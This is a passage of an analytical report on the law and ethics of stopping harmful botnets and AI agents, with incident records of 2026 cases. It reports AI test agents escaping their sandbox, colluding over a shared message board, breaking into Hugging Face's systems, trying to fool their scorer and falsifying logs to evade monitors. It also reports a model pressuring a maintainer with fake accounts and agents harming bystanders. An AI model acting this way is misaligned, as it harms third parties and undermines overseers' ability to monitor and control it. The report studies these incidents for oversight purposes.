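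The answer is less clear if the company only told its agent to stop the attacks and the agent itself decided to break in, because the statute requires intentional access. Masnick (2026), in *Ninth Circuit*, reports a general view that OpenAI and Anthropic are unlikely to have violated it when their models got into other organizations' systems during tests that summer, partly because no human had decided on a break-in. Stan (2026), in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, calls the question unsettled.

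If that view prevails, the law could reward vague instructions. A company that named the target would face prosecution, while one that asked its agent to "deal with it" might escape despite taking less care. A court could reasonably treat the two alike if the second company knew that its agent tended to break into computers, particularly if the agent had done so before.

The agent's developer is in a different position from the company that uses it. Perplexity escaped liability under the statute because its servers reached Amazon's only through the user's browser. Many agents run on a provider's machines and contact other computers directly, and Ropes & Gray warn that a court may treat that design differently.

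After a favorable ruling on access, a person could still be liable for knowingly sending a program or command to intentionally cause damage, because that offense does not require access to the computer. A shutdown command sent to someone else's agent could fall under it, since stopping a program impairs its availability. This could be true even if the agent was doing harm, because the definition of damage has no exception for harmful programs.

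The company has much more freedom on its own machines. It can block the attacking agent's traffic, close any accounts the agent has opened with it, and delete whatever the agent has left on the company's servers. If the attack continues, the company can contact the agent's operator or host, or ask a court to order them to stop it.

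## Ethical argument: when acting without consent is justified

Whether an intervention is legal does not determine whether it is right. In 2008 researchers at the security company TippingPoint found that they could remove malware from strangers' computers in a botnet called Kraken. They argued publicly about whether to do it, and the company decided against it. Whether that decision was right depends partly on how likely the removal was to do harm, which better evidence could show. It also depends on who may expose whom to a risk, and people can disagree about that even when they agree on how likely the harm is.

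### The Kraken debate

Kraken was a botnet of about 400,000 infected computers that sent spam. *Kraken Botnet Infiltration Triggers Ethics Debate* (Naraine, 2008) describes how Cody Pierce and Pedram Amini of TippingPoint worked out which domain names the infected computers would try in order to find their command server, and registered some of them. Over seven days, the researchers' server received more than 1.8 million requests, mostly from home broadband users.

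Kraken accepted updates from its command server, so the researchers could have sent one that removed it. Pierce told eWeek that cutting the machines off from the attackers would have taken "one more click of a button". Slashdot's *Kraken Infiltration Revives "Friendly Worm" Debate* pointed out that this clean-up would have relied on a server the researchers could turn off. They could have stopped the clean-up at any time, whereas Welchia's author had no way to stop the worm.

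Pierce and Amini favored cleaning the machines. Pierce compared an infected computer to a reckless driver who puts everyone on the street at risk. He also argued that someone who sees a mugging doesn't just watch and walk away.

David Endler, TippingPoint's director of security research, replied that "you really don't know what you're modifying" and asked, "What if that target system is responsible for someone's life support?" He also worried about liability and argued that seeing a burglar break a window doesn't entitle you to break another and go in after them. Andrew Hay of Q1 Labs, another security company, objected to sending a machine any command without its user's knowledge and approval, even for the good of the internet.

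Neither side's comparison fits well. Stopping a mugger doesn't usually mean altering the victim's property, and the researchers would not have had to break anything, because the infected machines were already contacting them. Endler's point about ignorance is stronger, because the researchers could tell that a machine was infected but not what its owner used it for.

### Arguments for and against a clean-up

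*A Case Study in Ethical Decision Making Regarding Remote Mitigation of Botnets* (Dittrich, Leder and Werner, 2010) sets out the arguments for and against intervening and leaves readers to decide. One example is the Storm botnet. In December 2008 a group at the University of Bonn, where Leder and Werner worked, showed that it could order infected machines to replace Storm with any program the group chose. The group had not tested its removal tool on every version of Windows. It also published part of the code, which someone less careful could have completed and used.

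Dittrich, Leder and Werner gave four arguments for cleaning infected computers without their owners' consent. An infection does more harm the longer it lasts. Anyone who could stop that harm but doesn't is allowing it to continue. Many owners don't know about the infection or can't deal with it, and would appreciate the help. Antivirus programs have also crashed computers, but still do mostly good. The arguments against it are that a clean-up never works on every machine, that no "good worm" had been completely good, and that uncoordinated action could crash systems used in patient care.

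They also listed the people with something at stake, including owners, researchers, internet providers, criminals, and members of the public who depend on the owners' services, such as health care and emergency calls. These members of the public are easy to overlook because they may never touch the infected computer and nobody would think to ask for their consent. A clean-up can also confuse other researchers who are studying the same botnet.

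The other example, the Conficker worm, shows that Endler's fear was realistic. It infected several hundred machines and critical medical equipment in American hospitals, as well as more than 800 computers at hospitals in Sheffield, England. In Houston, an infection closed the municipal courts, and police temporarily stopped making arrests for some minor offenses.

But these infections are also a reason to act. If malware is on a machine that keeps a patient alive, the patient is already in danger, so leaving the machine alone may not be safer. The hospital can tell which risk is greater and an outsider can't, so an intervener who can identify the hospital should call it before sending anything to the machine.

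### The Menlo principles

*The Menlo Report* (Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues, 2012) is a more general framework, funded by the US Department of Homeland Security. It adapts the Belmont Report, a 1979 guide to the ethics of medical and behavioral research, to research on computers and networks. Its four principles apply readily to a clean-up by researchers, though it was not written for police operations. The last column of the table applies the principles to Kraken.

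| Principle | What it requires | What it would mean for Kraken |
|---|---|---|
| Respect for persons | People decide for themselves whether to take part, and researchers also respect others whom the work affects | Ask the owners, or justify not asking |
| Beneficence | Researchers weigh probable harms and benefits for everyone affected, and reduce the harms | Test the removal on many kinds of machine and plan for failures |
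| Justice | Burdens and benefits fall fairly | Don't experiment on home users because they are the least likely to complain |
| Respect for law and public interest | Researchers check the law, explain their methods and answer for their actions | Publish who did it, what changed and whom to contact |

Under the American rules that *The Menlo Report* builds on, an ethics board can waive the need for consent if the research poses no more than minimal risk, doesn't harm the subjects' rights and welfare, and would be impracticable without the waiver. Where appropriate, the researchers must also inform the subjects afterwards. *The Menlo Report* mentions that this can be impossible with a botnet of hundreds of thousands of home computers.

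In the Kraken case, that would have met only one of the conditions. TippingPoint would also have had to show that the removal posed minimal risk, which Endler doubted. *The Menlo Report* suggests that internet providers may sometimes consent on their customers' behalf. That seems reasonable for a notice or a quarantine that the contract allows, but a provider knows little more than a researcher about what a customer's computer is doing.

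A companion document, *Applying Ethical Principles to Information and Communication Technology Research* (Bailey, Dittrich and Kenneally, 2013), adds that computer research can do harm much faster than medical research. Doctors give a drug to one patient at a time and can halt a trial when people fall ill, whereas a command can affect millions of devices within seconds.

An intervener could clean ten machines, then wait a day before cleaning more. With Kraken, though, waiting might have revealed little. Amini told eWeek that the researchers would never hear from a cleaned machine again, and they wouldn't have heard from a crashed one either. They would have needed another way to tell the two apart, such as a few volunteers who could report what happened.

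### Himma and Dittrich's conditions

In *Active Response to Computer Intrusions*, a 2005 handbook chapter, Dittrich and Himma considered how far private victims may go in responding to an attack. Himma is a philosopher, and Dittrich had spent years investigating intrusions at the University of Washington. Dittrich, Bailey and Dietrich (2009) write in *Towards Community Standards for Ethical Behavior in Computer Security Research* that the chapter relies mainly on principles of defense, necessity and evidence.

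According to Himma (2004), in *The Ethics of Tracing Hacker Attacks through the Machines of Innocent Persons*, the defense principle permits proportionate force to repel an attack if the force harms only those responsible. Most people also allow force against an innocent attacker, such as someone who is insane, and an infected computer looks like one. Himma thought the principle could not justify tracing a hacker through other people's machines, because tracing doesn't stop the attack. Removing the malware does stop it, at least from that machine, so a clean-up more plausibly counts as defense.

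The necessity principle covers innocent bystanders. Himma imagines an attacker throwing firebombs at a house with a child inside, from the land of a neighbor who is away. The child's parent may cross the neighbor's land to stop the attack. In general, a person may infringe an innocent person's right if four conditions hold:

- the action is reasonably likely to do great good
- that good is significantly more valuable than what the right protects
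- there is no way to achieve it without infringing the right
- the person otherwise respects the innocent person's rights

Under the evidence principle, people must also have adequate reason, before they act, to believe that these conditions are met. It isn't enough for the conditions to turn out to have been met.

Himma also considered whether the police could act instead. They were usually too slow to trace an attack while it was happening, which Himma blamed on limited funding. Even so, Himma concluded that private victims should not normally trace attacks through innocent people's machines, because a competent hacker routes the attack through several of them, so the trace will probably fail. In *Targeting the innocent* (Himma, 2004), Himma objected to more aggressive countermeasures because victims can't reliably predict the consequences.

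Dittrich and colleagues describe a campaign that failed all three principles. In 2004 the internet company Lycos Europe released a screensaver that used up the bandwidth of websites linked to spam, and more than 100,000 people installed it. Lycos had not shown that lawsuits or other measures would fail and couldn't guarantee that every target was guilty.

### An invented case

Suppose an attacker is using 10,000 infected computers to steal from strangers, who will lose $300,000 over the next 30 days. A researcher can send a command that removes the malware from 95 percent of the machines, which would prevent about $285,000 of the theft. The researcher thinks the command will crash one machine in 1,000, costing its owner $500. The researcher doesn't know that one of the infected computers is monitoring a hospital patient. If that computer crashes, the patient has a one in ten chance of dying.

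The command is necessary only to prevent harm that milder measures would not. If internet providers would immediately quarantine 8,000 of the machines, the researcher can count only the benefit of cleaning the other 2,000, which is about $57,000. The researcher should call the providers first.

If the providers refuse to help, the clean-up looks proportionate. It would prevent $285,000 of theft, but it would also crash about ten machines, cost their owners $5,000 in total, and carry a one in 10,000 chance of killing the patient. That is $2.85 billion of prevented theft for each expected death.

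However, the evidence may not support those odds. If the researcher has tried the command on 50 computers and none crashed, that rules out only crash rates above about 6 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. The table shows how much this matters.

| | One machine in 1,000 crashes | Six machines in 100 crash |
|---|---|---|
| Theft prevented | $285,000 | $285,000 |
| Machines crashed | 10 | 600 |
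| Cost to their owners | $5,000 | $300,000 |
| Chance that the patient dies | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 170 |

At the higher crash rate, the clean-up does more harm to the owners than it prevents for the attacker's victims. The researcher would need about 3,000 tests without a crash to be similarly confident that the rate was no higher than one in 1,000. The test machines would also have to resemble the real ones, and few laboratories have old hospital monitors to test on.

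The police may be better placed to act. In the Exchange case, nine days passed between the FBI's scan and the start of its warrant. A similar delay here would cost strangers about $86,000, but a judge would review the plan and the police could use the time for testing. The researcher would have a stronger case if the police had refused or needed six months, but merely assuming that they are slow does not meet this condition.

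After only 50 tests, the researcher should not send the command. Himma's conditions would probably permit it after several thousand tests on varied machines and refusals from the providers and the police, if preventing $285,000 of theft counts as a great good.

### Consent as a near-absolute limit

Some people would reject the command even then. Hay held that an outsider can't make the decision for the user, whatever the benefit. The computer scientist Eugene Spafford allowed an exception only in extreme cases, such as saving a life in an emergency. In *Building an Active Computer Security Ethics Community*, Dittrich, Bailey and Dietrich (2011) ask whether good outcomes can ever justify controlling machines one doesn't own.

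The best argument for a strict limit is that anyone could invoke a looser rule. A careful researcher and BrickerBot's author can each believe that the benefits outweigh the harm, and an owner has no way to choose between them. The owner may also have good reasons for refusing that an outsider wouldn't think of, so the right to refuse shouldn't depend on whether outsiders agree.

Asking for consent also works more often than one might expect. In *The Conflicts Facing Those Responding to Cyberconflict*, Dittrich (2009) recalls telephoning a company in 1999 whose server held attackers' files. The company checked Dittrich's identity and gave permission to analyze the files, on condition that its name stayed secret. The analysis produced the first detailed technical account of tools that make many computers flood a target at once. On other calls, some people got angry and hung up, and a few turned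 out to be the intruder or someone helping the intruder.

Telephone calls can't reach hundreds of thousands of owners, and few owners respond when asked for consent, as the FBI found with Coreflood. If intervention always requires consent, the harm falls on people who never consented to being attacked.

### A duty to rescue third parties

Pierce's comparison with a mugging rests on a duty to help. On this view, TippingPoint's researchers chose to let strangers be harmed when they left the machines alone, because they knew about the harm and had an easy way to reduce it. An owner's wish not to be disturbed seems a weak reason to let criminals keep using the owner's computer against other people, particularly when the owner has no use for the malware.

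This argument strongly supports doing something, but it gives weaker support for sending the command. Rescuers normally accept a burden or risk themselves, but here the owners and the people who depend on them would bear most of it. The parent in Himma's example does no damage by crossing the neighbor's land. If the parent could save the house only by knocking down the neighbor's wall, most people would still approve but expect the parent to pay for the wall. Many would not approve if the parent had to endanger the neighbor's own child. TippingPoint could also have met at least part of the duty by giving the infected addresses to internet providers.

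### Does a negligent owner lose the right to object?

An owner who has ignored six warnings seems to have less right to complain than one who never received any. In its discussion of self-defense, The Volokh Conspiracy raised the question of whether a victim's right to act against a hijacked computer should depend on its owner's negligence. The argument that it should is that ownership brings duties as well as rights. Owners who know their machine is hurting others and could easily fix it, but don't, are letting other people suffer losses to save themselves trouble, so they have little claim to be left alone.

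Himma holds that people forfeit a right only by expressly agreeing to give it up or by a culpable act that infringes innocent people's rights. An owner who ignored warnings might qualify, but the many owners who don't know their computers are infected would not, and an intervener usually can't tell the two apart.

An owner's neglect might entitle an outsider to remove the malware, but not to read the owner's files or destroy the machine. It also can't affect the rights of anyone else, such as the patients of a hospital that was careless with its computers.

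### Whether only public authorities may act

Others hold that the decision belongs to the state, however good a private person's reasons are. Himma noted that a legitimate state may do things that private people may not, such as tax and punish. Deciding whose computer to put at risk for whose benefit is arguably another such power. Published rules can bind a public authority, courts can review its actions, and voters can replace it. Owners have not individually agreed to what the authority does, but they have some say in its rules, and they have no say in what TippingPoint does.

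In March 2009 the BBC bought the use of a botnet from criminals for a television program. It sent spam to its own test accounts, left messages on the infected computers and then disabled the malware. A law firm suggested that the BBC had probably broken the law. Dittrich and colleagues record that the BBC cited a "powerful public interest" in showing how easily people could obtain and use such malware. That may be true, but the BBC, a private body, relied on its own judgment to decide this for everyone whose computer it used.

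Bellaby (2023), in *The Ethics of Hacking*, argues that private hackers can sometimes be legitimate, and sets out an ethical framework for what they may do and to what end. This view is strongest where the state is unwilling or unable to act, because victims would otherwise have no protection. Private interveners can also meet some of the standards expected of those who seek a court's approval. The Honeynet Project's *Thoughts on the Microsoft's "Operation b71" (Zeus botnet civil legal action)* (2012) urged researchers to explain harms and benefits in plain language that a judge could understand, as Microsoft had done in its court filings.

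Public authority matters, but it can't replace the other conditions. A badly tested command is no less likely to crash a patient's monitor when a warrant authorizes it. A warrant does give the public someone to hold responsible, and a volunteer could partly match that by giving a real name, publishing the method and promising to pay for damage.

### Disagreements about facts and about morality

Much of the Kraken dispute was about facts. Pierce and Endler could both have learned something from a trial on a few thousand varied computers, or from a survey of what the machines in one region were used for. Whether owners would be grateful is also a factual question. Dittrich, Leder and Werner mention a grandmother who would appreciate help, while most of the owners who contacted the man behind the MikroTik repairs were outraged, but neither is a representative sample of owners.

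Better evidence would narrow the dispute but not end it. Suppose everyone accepts that the hypothetical clean-up carries a one in 10,000 risk of killing the patient. Someone who weighs harms against benefits would send the command. Hay would still refuse, and so might someone who believes that no amount of recovered money justifies even a small risk to the life of a person who gains nothing from it.

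People accept some risks of this kind. Drivers expose pedestrians to a small chance of death every day, but most pedestrians also benefit from traffic, and drivers need a license and usually insurance. The comparison with antivirus programs has a similar weakness, because the computer's owner normally chose to install the program.

The disagreement shrinks when both acting and refusing to act put lives at risk. If the botnet were jamming an emergency line, and this gave a caller a one in 100 chance of dying in the next hour, the caller's risk would be 100 times the risk that the command poses to the patient. Even Spafford's exception could cover sending the command in that case.

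Most botnets, however, steal money or send spam, so the choice is usually between strangers' losses and a smaller risk to owners. A promise of compensation would answer only part of the objection, because no payment could compensate the patient. But in the invented case, $5,000 would cover the expected damage to the crashed machines, and an intervener unwilling to set that much aside should not ask the owners to bear it.

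## Incident records: AI agents that broke into other systems, and who stopped them

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets online. Hugging Face shut them out of its own machines without knowing who was running them. OpenAI could have stopped the agents altogether, but it did not connect them to the attack until a week later. In the published accounts of this incident and several smaller ones, no outsider entered an operator's systems to stop an agent.

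### How the agents reached Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could attack software. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which it also sells. The other, a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, did most of the damage. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent receives a flaw in a program and must turn it into a working attack. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment that OpenAI had tried to close off from the internet. OpenAI had also switched off some of the safeguards that normally stop the models from hacking, so that it could see what they were capable of.

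In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI explains that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that some may be impossible. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for other ways to pass. All the sandboxes downloaded software through a shared server, so the agents left each other messages on it. They then used a previously unknown flaw in the server to reach the internet. There they found login details that some Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed, and used these and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to break into them.

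Between July 11 and 13, by OpenAI's count, the agents ran commands on 41 of the servers that process datasets for Hugging Face, gained administrator-level control of part of its infrastructure and copied four private code repositories. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* calls this the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models compromising an uninvolved party's systems from start to finish by themselves.

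### Hugging Face shuts the agents out

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion through a monitoring system that uses AI to sort security alerts. It closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen credentials and told law enforcement. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reported more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. The company could tell that the attacker was a system of autonomous agents, but not which model they ran on or who had sent them.

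Hugging Face first tried to analyze the log of those actions with commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could download and run on its own machines, and finished in hours an analysis that it estimated would normally take days. A smaller company without spare computing power might have had to wait much longer.

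The disclosure dates Hugging Face's response only to "earlier this week" and does not give the day it cut the agents off. OpenAI dates the last of the intrusion to July 13. KQED credits Hugging Face with shutting the attack down on its own. However, many of the agents' runs ended early on July 12 for reasons outside investigators could not determine, so the attack may have been weakening before Hugging Face acted. Replacing the credentials still mattered, because agents could otherwise have used the old ones to return.

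Hugging Face could defend its own machines without knowing who was running the agents, but it needed to know that before it could ask anyone to stop them at their source. Its best guesses were that the agents ran on a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or on a model that anyone could download. Neither guess would have led it to an AI company's internal tests.

A better clue was the address of the shared OpenAI server, which OpenAI says also turned up in Hugging Face's investigation. OpenAI does not say when Hugging Face found it, or whether anyone there recognized it at the time. The two companies were in touch on July 17, but only because OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, wanted to know whether the attacker had reached its data. They took another three days to realize they were investigating the same agents.

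### What OpenAI stopped, and when

OpenAI had several earlier chances to step in. In late May, one of its teams saw agents leaving messages on the shared server and reaching the internet when they weren't supposed to. On-call staff traced a June 27 monitoring alert to ExploitGym but advised that the test did not need to stop. A week later, the agents' activity crashed the server. Staff then found that someone had gained administrator access to it, so they took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it.

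Testing resumed on July 7, and the next day agents reached the internet through the rebuilt server. OpenAI had reported the first flaw to JFrog, which makes the server software. JFrog could fix its software but couldn't switch off this server, because OpenAI ran it.

The table lists the main steps in OpenAI's response, as the company reports them.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| June 27 | Investigated an alert and let the test continue |
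| July 5–7 | Took the shared server offline, rebuilt it and resumed testing |
| July 17 | Contacted Hugging Face as a customer |
| July 19 | Investigated a new alert and began stopping the ExploitGym runs |
| July 20 | Linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack, told Hugging Face and blocked the test completely |
| July 21 | Disclosed its part in the incident publicly |
| July 23 | Reported that it had shut down all work with the research model's family and locked away the models' files |
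| July 25 | Stopped all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it |
| July 29 | Shut down one more version that it had since found |

The July 19 alert was about agents that had started attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, not Hugging Face, and OpenAI began stopping the tests because of those attacks. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) stresses that the company was unaware of the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), citing Reuters, adds that OpenAI noticed only well after the threat was contained and the FBI had been alerted.

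After the alert, staff took about five and a half hours to begin stopping the runs. In that time the agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and took full control of a machine underneath the shared server. On July 20, staff removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created. They also disabled 311 folders the agents had used for messages.

Stopping one group of agents also did not remove what it had left behind. On July 19, agents running on a different model found keys and code from earlier agents on the server and used them to regain administrator access. A web shell poses the same problem after the intruder who installed it has gone.

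OpenAI owned the machines, employed the people who had built the models and could read the agents' written reasoning. It still took ten days after stopping the first runs to shut down the last known version of the model. An outsider who broke into one of OpenAI's servers would probably not have found every version.

OpenAI now argues that its normal safeguards would have caught the problem earlier. It ran an automatic reviewer over records of the incident, and the reviewer flagged most of the dangerous actions. That is encouraging, but OpenAI chose and ran the test itself, already knowing what the agents had done.

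### The customer on Modal

Modal, which rents out computing power, was hosting a customer's application that would run any code people sent it, without requiring a password. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) linked the application to a cybersecurity benchmark, which OpenAI identifies as CyberGym.

On July 9 the agents took control of the application's container, a self-contained environment on Modal's machines. They used it as a relay, so some of the attack on Hugging Face came from the customer's container rather than from OpenAI. Later they used credentials they had stolen to connect the container to Hugging Face's private network.

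Early coverage described Modal itself as a victim. Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had "breached a second technology company", and noted that neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face had named Modal in their accounts that week. Reuters was the first to name it. Modal replied in *A note on the Hugging Face agent incident* that the agents had stayed inside one customer's container and affected no other customer. Modal has an obvious interest in that distinction, but OpenAI's report supports it, and Hugging Face corrected its wording.

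The customer had invited strangers to run code for a benchmark, which is a kind of permission, but it hardly covers taking over the container and attacking another company from it. Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) quotes Modal's technology chief, Akshat Bubna, as saying that the setup "allowed anyone on the internet" to run code.

The customer could have cut off this relay by taking the application down, Modal could probably have suspended the application under its contract, and Hugging Face could have blocked its traffic. OpenAI's report doesn't explain who ended the agents' use of the container, or whether anybody asked the customer first. Like the accounting firm with the infected server, the customer may have had no reason to look for a problem because the application still worked.

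### The stranger's account

On July 9 the agents found a login in a public archive of leaked text. It belonged to a user of a storage service that OpenAI calls only "Organization 1". Until July 13 the agents used the account to store stolen credentials, attack files and information copied from Hugging Face.

Soon after the alert on July 19, OpenAI, the operator of the agents, began what it describes as "a controlled process to preserve and remove" the publicly accessible files in someone else's account. This is the closest the incident came to remediation without consent.

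OpenAI saved the files before deleting them and found that they included credentials for Hugging Face. It contacted Hugging Face so that the company could replace the credentials. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in, and that the same storage account had appeared in its own investigation. Without the saved copies, OpenAI might have taken longer to learn what its agents had done. The FBI also copied the Exchange web shells before deleting them, though mainly to keep evidence of a crime.

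OpenAI does not explain how it removed the files. It may have asked the storage company, which could act under its contract with the user, or asked the user for permission. It could also have logged in with the leaked password, as the agents had, but that would be hard to defend when it could have called the storage company instead. The phrase "controlled process" suggests something more orderly, but it doesn't establish that the account's owner agreed.

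The owner probably had no use for most of the files. But at least one agent had also added a label to an existing repository under a leaked login for the same service, so anyone cleaning up would have had to separate the agents' changes from the user's own work. The user was the best person to ask.

The evidence on notification is only slightly better. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI promised on July 28 to "notify service owners directly". *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that a spokesperson said in November that the company had "notified affected organizations". According to Quartz (2026), there were four accounts, each on a different service.

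A "service owner" is most naturally the company that runs a service, such as Modal, rather than the person whose account the agents used. On that reading, OpenAI has publicly said that it informed organizations. Its report does not show that the Modal customer or the owner of the storage account was told or agreed to anything. The companies may have passed the message on, as internet providers are supposed to do for the FBI.

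On July 10, an agent found working logins for 14 Hugging Face users and posted them where other agents could use them. Hugging Face promised to contact affected parties and advised all its users to replace their access tokens. A user who missed that advice may never have known that an AI agent had their login.

### What the outside investigators found

OpenAI invited two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, to examine the agents' behavior. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, along with the messages on the shared server.

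About 1,200 agents used the message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had described the agents as searching for answers to the test, but METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. Many had already found a way to produce the right answer but expected the scorer to check how they got it. As far as METR could tell, no such check existed, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

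The investigators also found that one agent coordinated much of the work, sending roughly a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Shutting down this agent would probably not have stopped the attack, because only nine of 30 agents that METR picked at random had received work that could be traced back to it. The message board was a better target because all the agents on it depended on the same server. Disabling it was a little like seizing a botnet's command server, and only OpenAI could do it.

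METR also reports that some agents had worked out how to make their logs show a different command from the one they ran. It found small substitutions of this kind in about 7 percent of the records it evaluated. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it saw affected the logs its graders and monitors rely on. The two findings may concern different logs, but investigators of a future incident shouldn't assume an agent's own record is complete.

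The review was only partly independent. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI set the period under review, from June 26 to July 13, and could remove confidential information before publication. METR stated that nothing removed was important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise. It also acknowledged considering, while drafting, that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outside reviewers.

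METR did not examine OpenAI's response, which is a more serious limit for the question of who stopped the agents. The dates in the table above therefore come from OpenAI alone. CrowdStrike helped OpenAI check its main findings, but OpenAI had hired it to do so. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigators to be able to interview staff, see complete records and run the models themselves.

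### California's lawsuit

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack entirely foreseeable because OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. The state also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, the company ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. OpenAI's report supports much of that chronology, including the June 27 decision to let the test continue, but it does not support the state's conclusion about what the company knew.

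According to the complaint, OpenAI also told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a figure it had not published. YAC News' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face AI agent attack* (2026) reports that, according to the state, OpenAI had made 27 incidents public. If both figures count the same kind of event, the public knew about only about a third of them. Many of the others may have been minor or ended inside OpenAI's own systems, but outsiders can't check that.

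The state and OpenAI seem to disagree about how the company found out. According to the state, OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. OpenAI reports that its own alert came first, on July 19, and that contact with Hugging Face supplied the link a day later. The disagreement bears on whether OpenAI's monitoring eventually worked or the company depended on its victim to tell it.

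No court has yet tested the complaint's allegations. OpenAI responded that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to its technical report and the outside review as signs of openness. The state says its subpoenas produced little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

California is asking the court for an injunction, civil penalties and an order to abate a public nuisance. Under the old rule, a neighbor could sometimes enter someone else's land to clear a blocked drain. California instead wants a judge to make OpenAI fix the problem itself, which is slower but does not require outsiders to enter the company's computers.

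### Smaller incidents

The Hugging Face case is unusually well documented. For most other incidents, the public record is a news report, a sentence in a lawsuit or a statement from the organization that ran the agent.

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal for data from Medicare, the public health insurance system. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the government was not told until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The portal's administrators could have closed the way in and checked what the agent had seen, but they didn't know about the breach for up to three months. Prompt notice would have been more useful to them than any power to enter OpenAI's systems.

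Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which four nonprofits filed against several AI companies, cites the Australian case and others from press reports. In one, an agent tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library. In another, an Anthropic model sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. The agent in Philadelphia had only done what any member of the public can do, so the police had no intruder to remove. They could disregard the report, but stopping the agent from sending more was up to whoever ran it.

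The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, caused an incident in July 2026. During a test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute ran the test with internet access and without the usual safeguards against hacking. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), it reports that no harm resulted.

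The maintainer could refuse the code, and the site that hosted the project could close the fake accounts, but only the institute could end the test. When the institute later replayed the scenario, telling the model that its target was a real and unrelated person did not make it attack less often. A maintainer who pleaded with the agent directly might therefore have failed to stop it, but fortunately people could identify the institute and call it.

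In February 2026, an AI agent published an article attacking a volunteer who helps maintain Matplotlib, free software for drawing charts, after the volunteer turned down code the agent had submitted. Nobody knew who operated the agent. The websites it used could have closed its accounts or taken down the article, but the agent would have kept running and could have opened accounts elsewhere.

There was nobody to ask in this last case, so breaking into the operator's computer might seem more tempting than in the others. But an outsider would also have had the least idea whose computer it was or what else was on it. The harm was to a person's reputation, and taking down the article would have addressed that more directly than disabling a stranger's machine.

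### Whether anyone broke in to stop an agent

No known public record of these incidents shows an outsider entering an operator's systems to stop an agent. Hugging Face worked on its own machines. OpenAI stopped its own tests, and may have acted without an owner's consent in only one place, the stranger's storage account. The FBI had heard about the Hugging Face attack, but neither company describes the FBI taking control of any computer.

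A company may have broken into a stranger's server to stop an AI agent without anyone reporting it. The company would have good reason to keep quiet, since it might have committed a crime. The operator might also have mistaken the intrusion for an ordinary attack or a technical fault.

Still, the Hugging Face case suggests that such an attempt could have gone badly. If the company had tried to trace the agents to their source on July 12, it would first have reached its own users' accounts, the container on Modal and the stranger's storage account. The owners of these had at most left a password or an application exposed. Himma's objection to tracing attackers through innocent people's machines applies to all three. Disabling the container could have destroyed the customer's work, and it might not have stopped the agents, because they had other relays.

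If Hugging Face had recognized the address of OpenAI's server when it shut the agents out, it could have called OpenAI, and OpenAI could have stopped the tests up to six days before it did. A call then would have been too late to prevent the theft of Hugging Face's code, but early enough to prevent the attack on OpenAI's own systems.

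## Legal powers over AI agents, and how far the precedents carry

Calling the operator works only if someone knows who the operator is and the operator agrees to stop the agent. Otherwise, an outsider needs an authority that can order a stop, or help from a company the agent depends on. Few laws give an authority that power over AI. Those that do allow orders to the companies that supply or run a system, but don't authorize officials to enter the operator's computer. The FBI entered private servers to delete web shells under a rule for damaged computers, but a server running an agent is usually working as its operator intended.

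### How often anyone stopped a harmful AI system

In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) found that nothing stopped the system in about 80 percent of recorded AI incidents. Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, used the May 2026 version of the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of reported harms and near misses that then held 1,480 incidents. Perez set aside 80 to develop rules for classifying incidents and excluded another 187 because AI was only incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

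Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, read the reports on each incident and independently recorded what had stopped the system, if anything, and whether it could have been stopped. Perez settled their disagreements, deciding some cases personally and the rest by fixed rules.

Nothing stopped the system in 972 incidents. In the other 241, the system was most often withdrawn by a company or other private organization (76 cases). Government agencies ordered 58 stops and courts ordered 41. Platforms or cloud providers cut off 34 systems, and a technical cutoff inside the system stopped the remaining 32.

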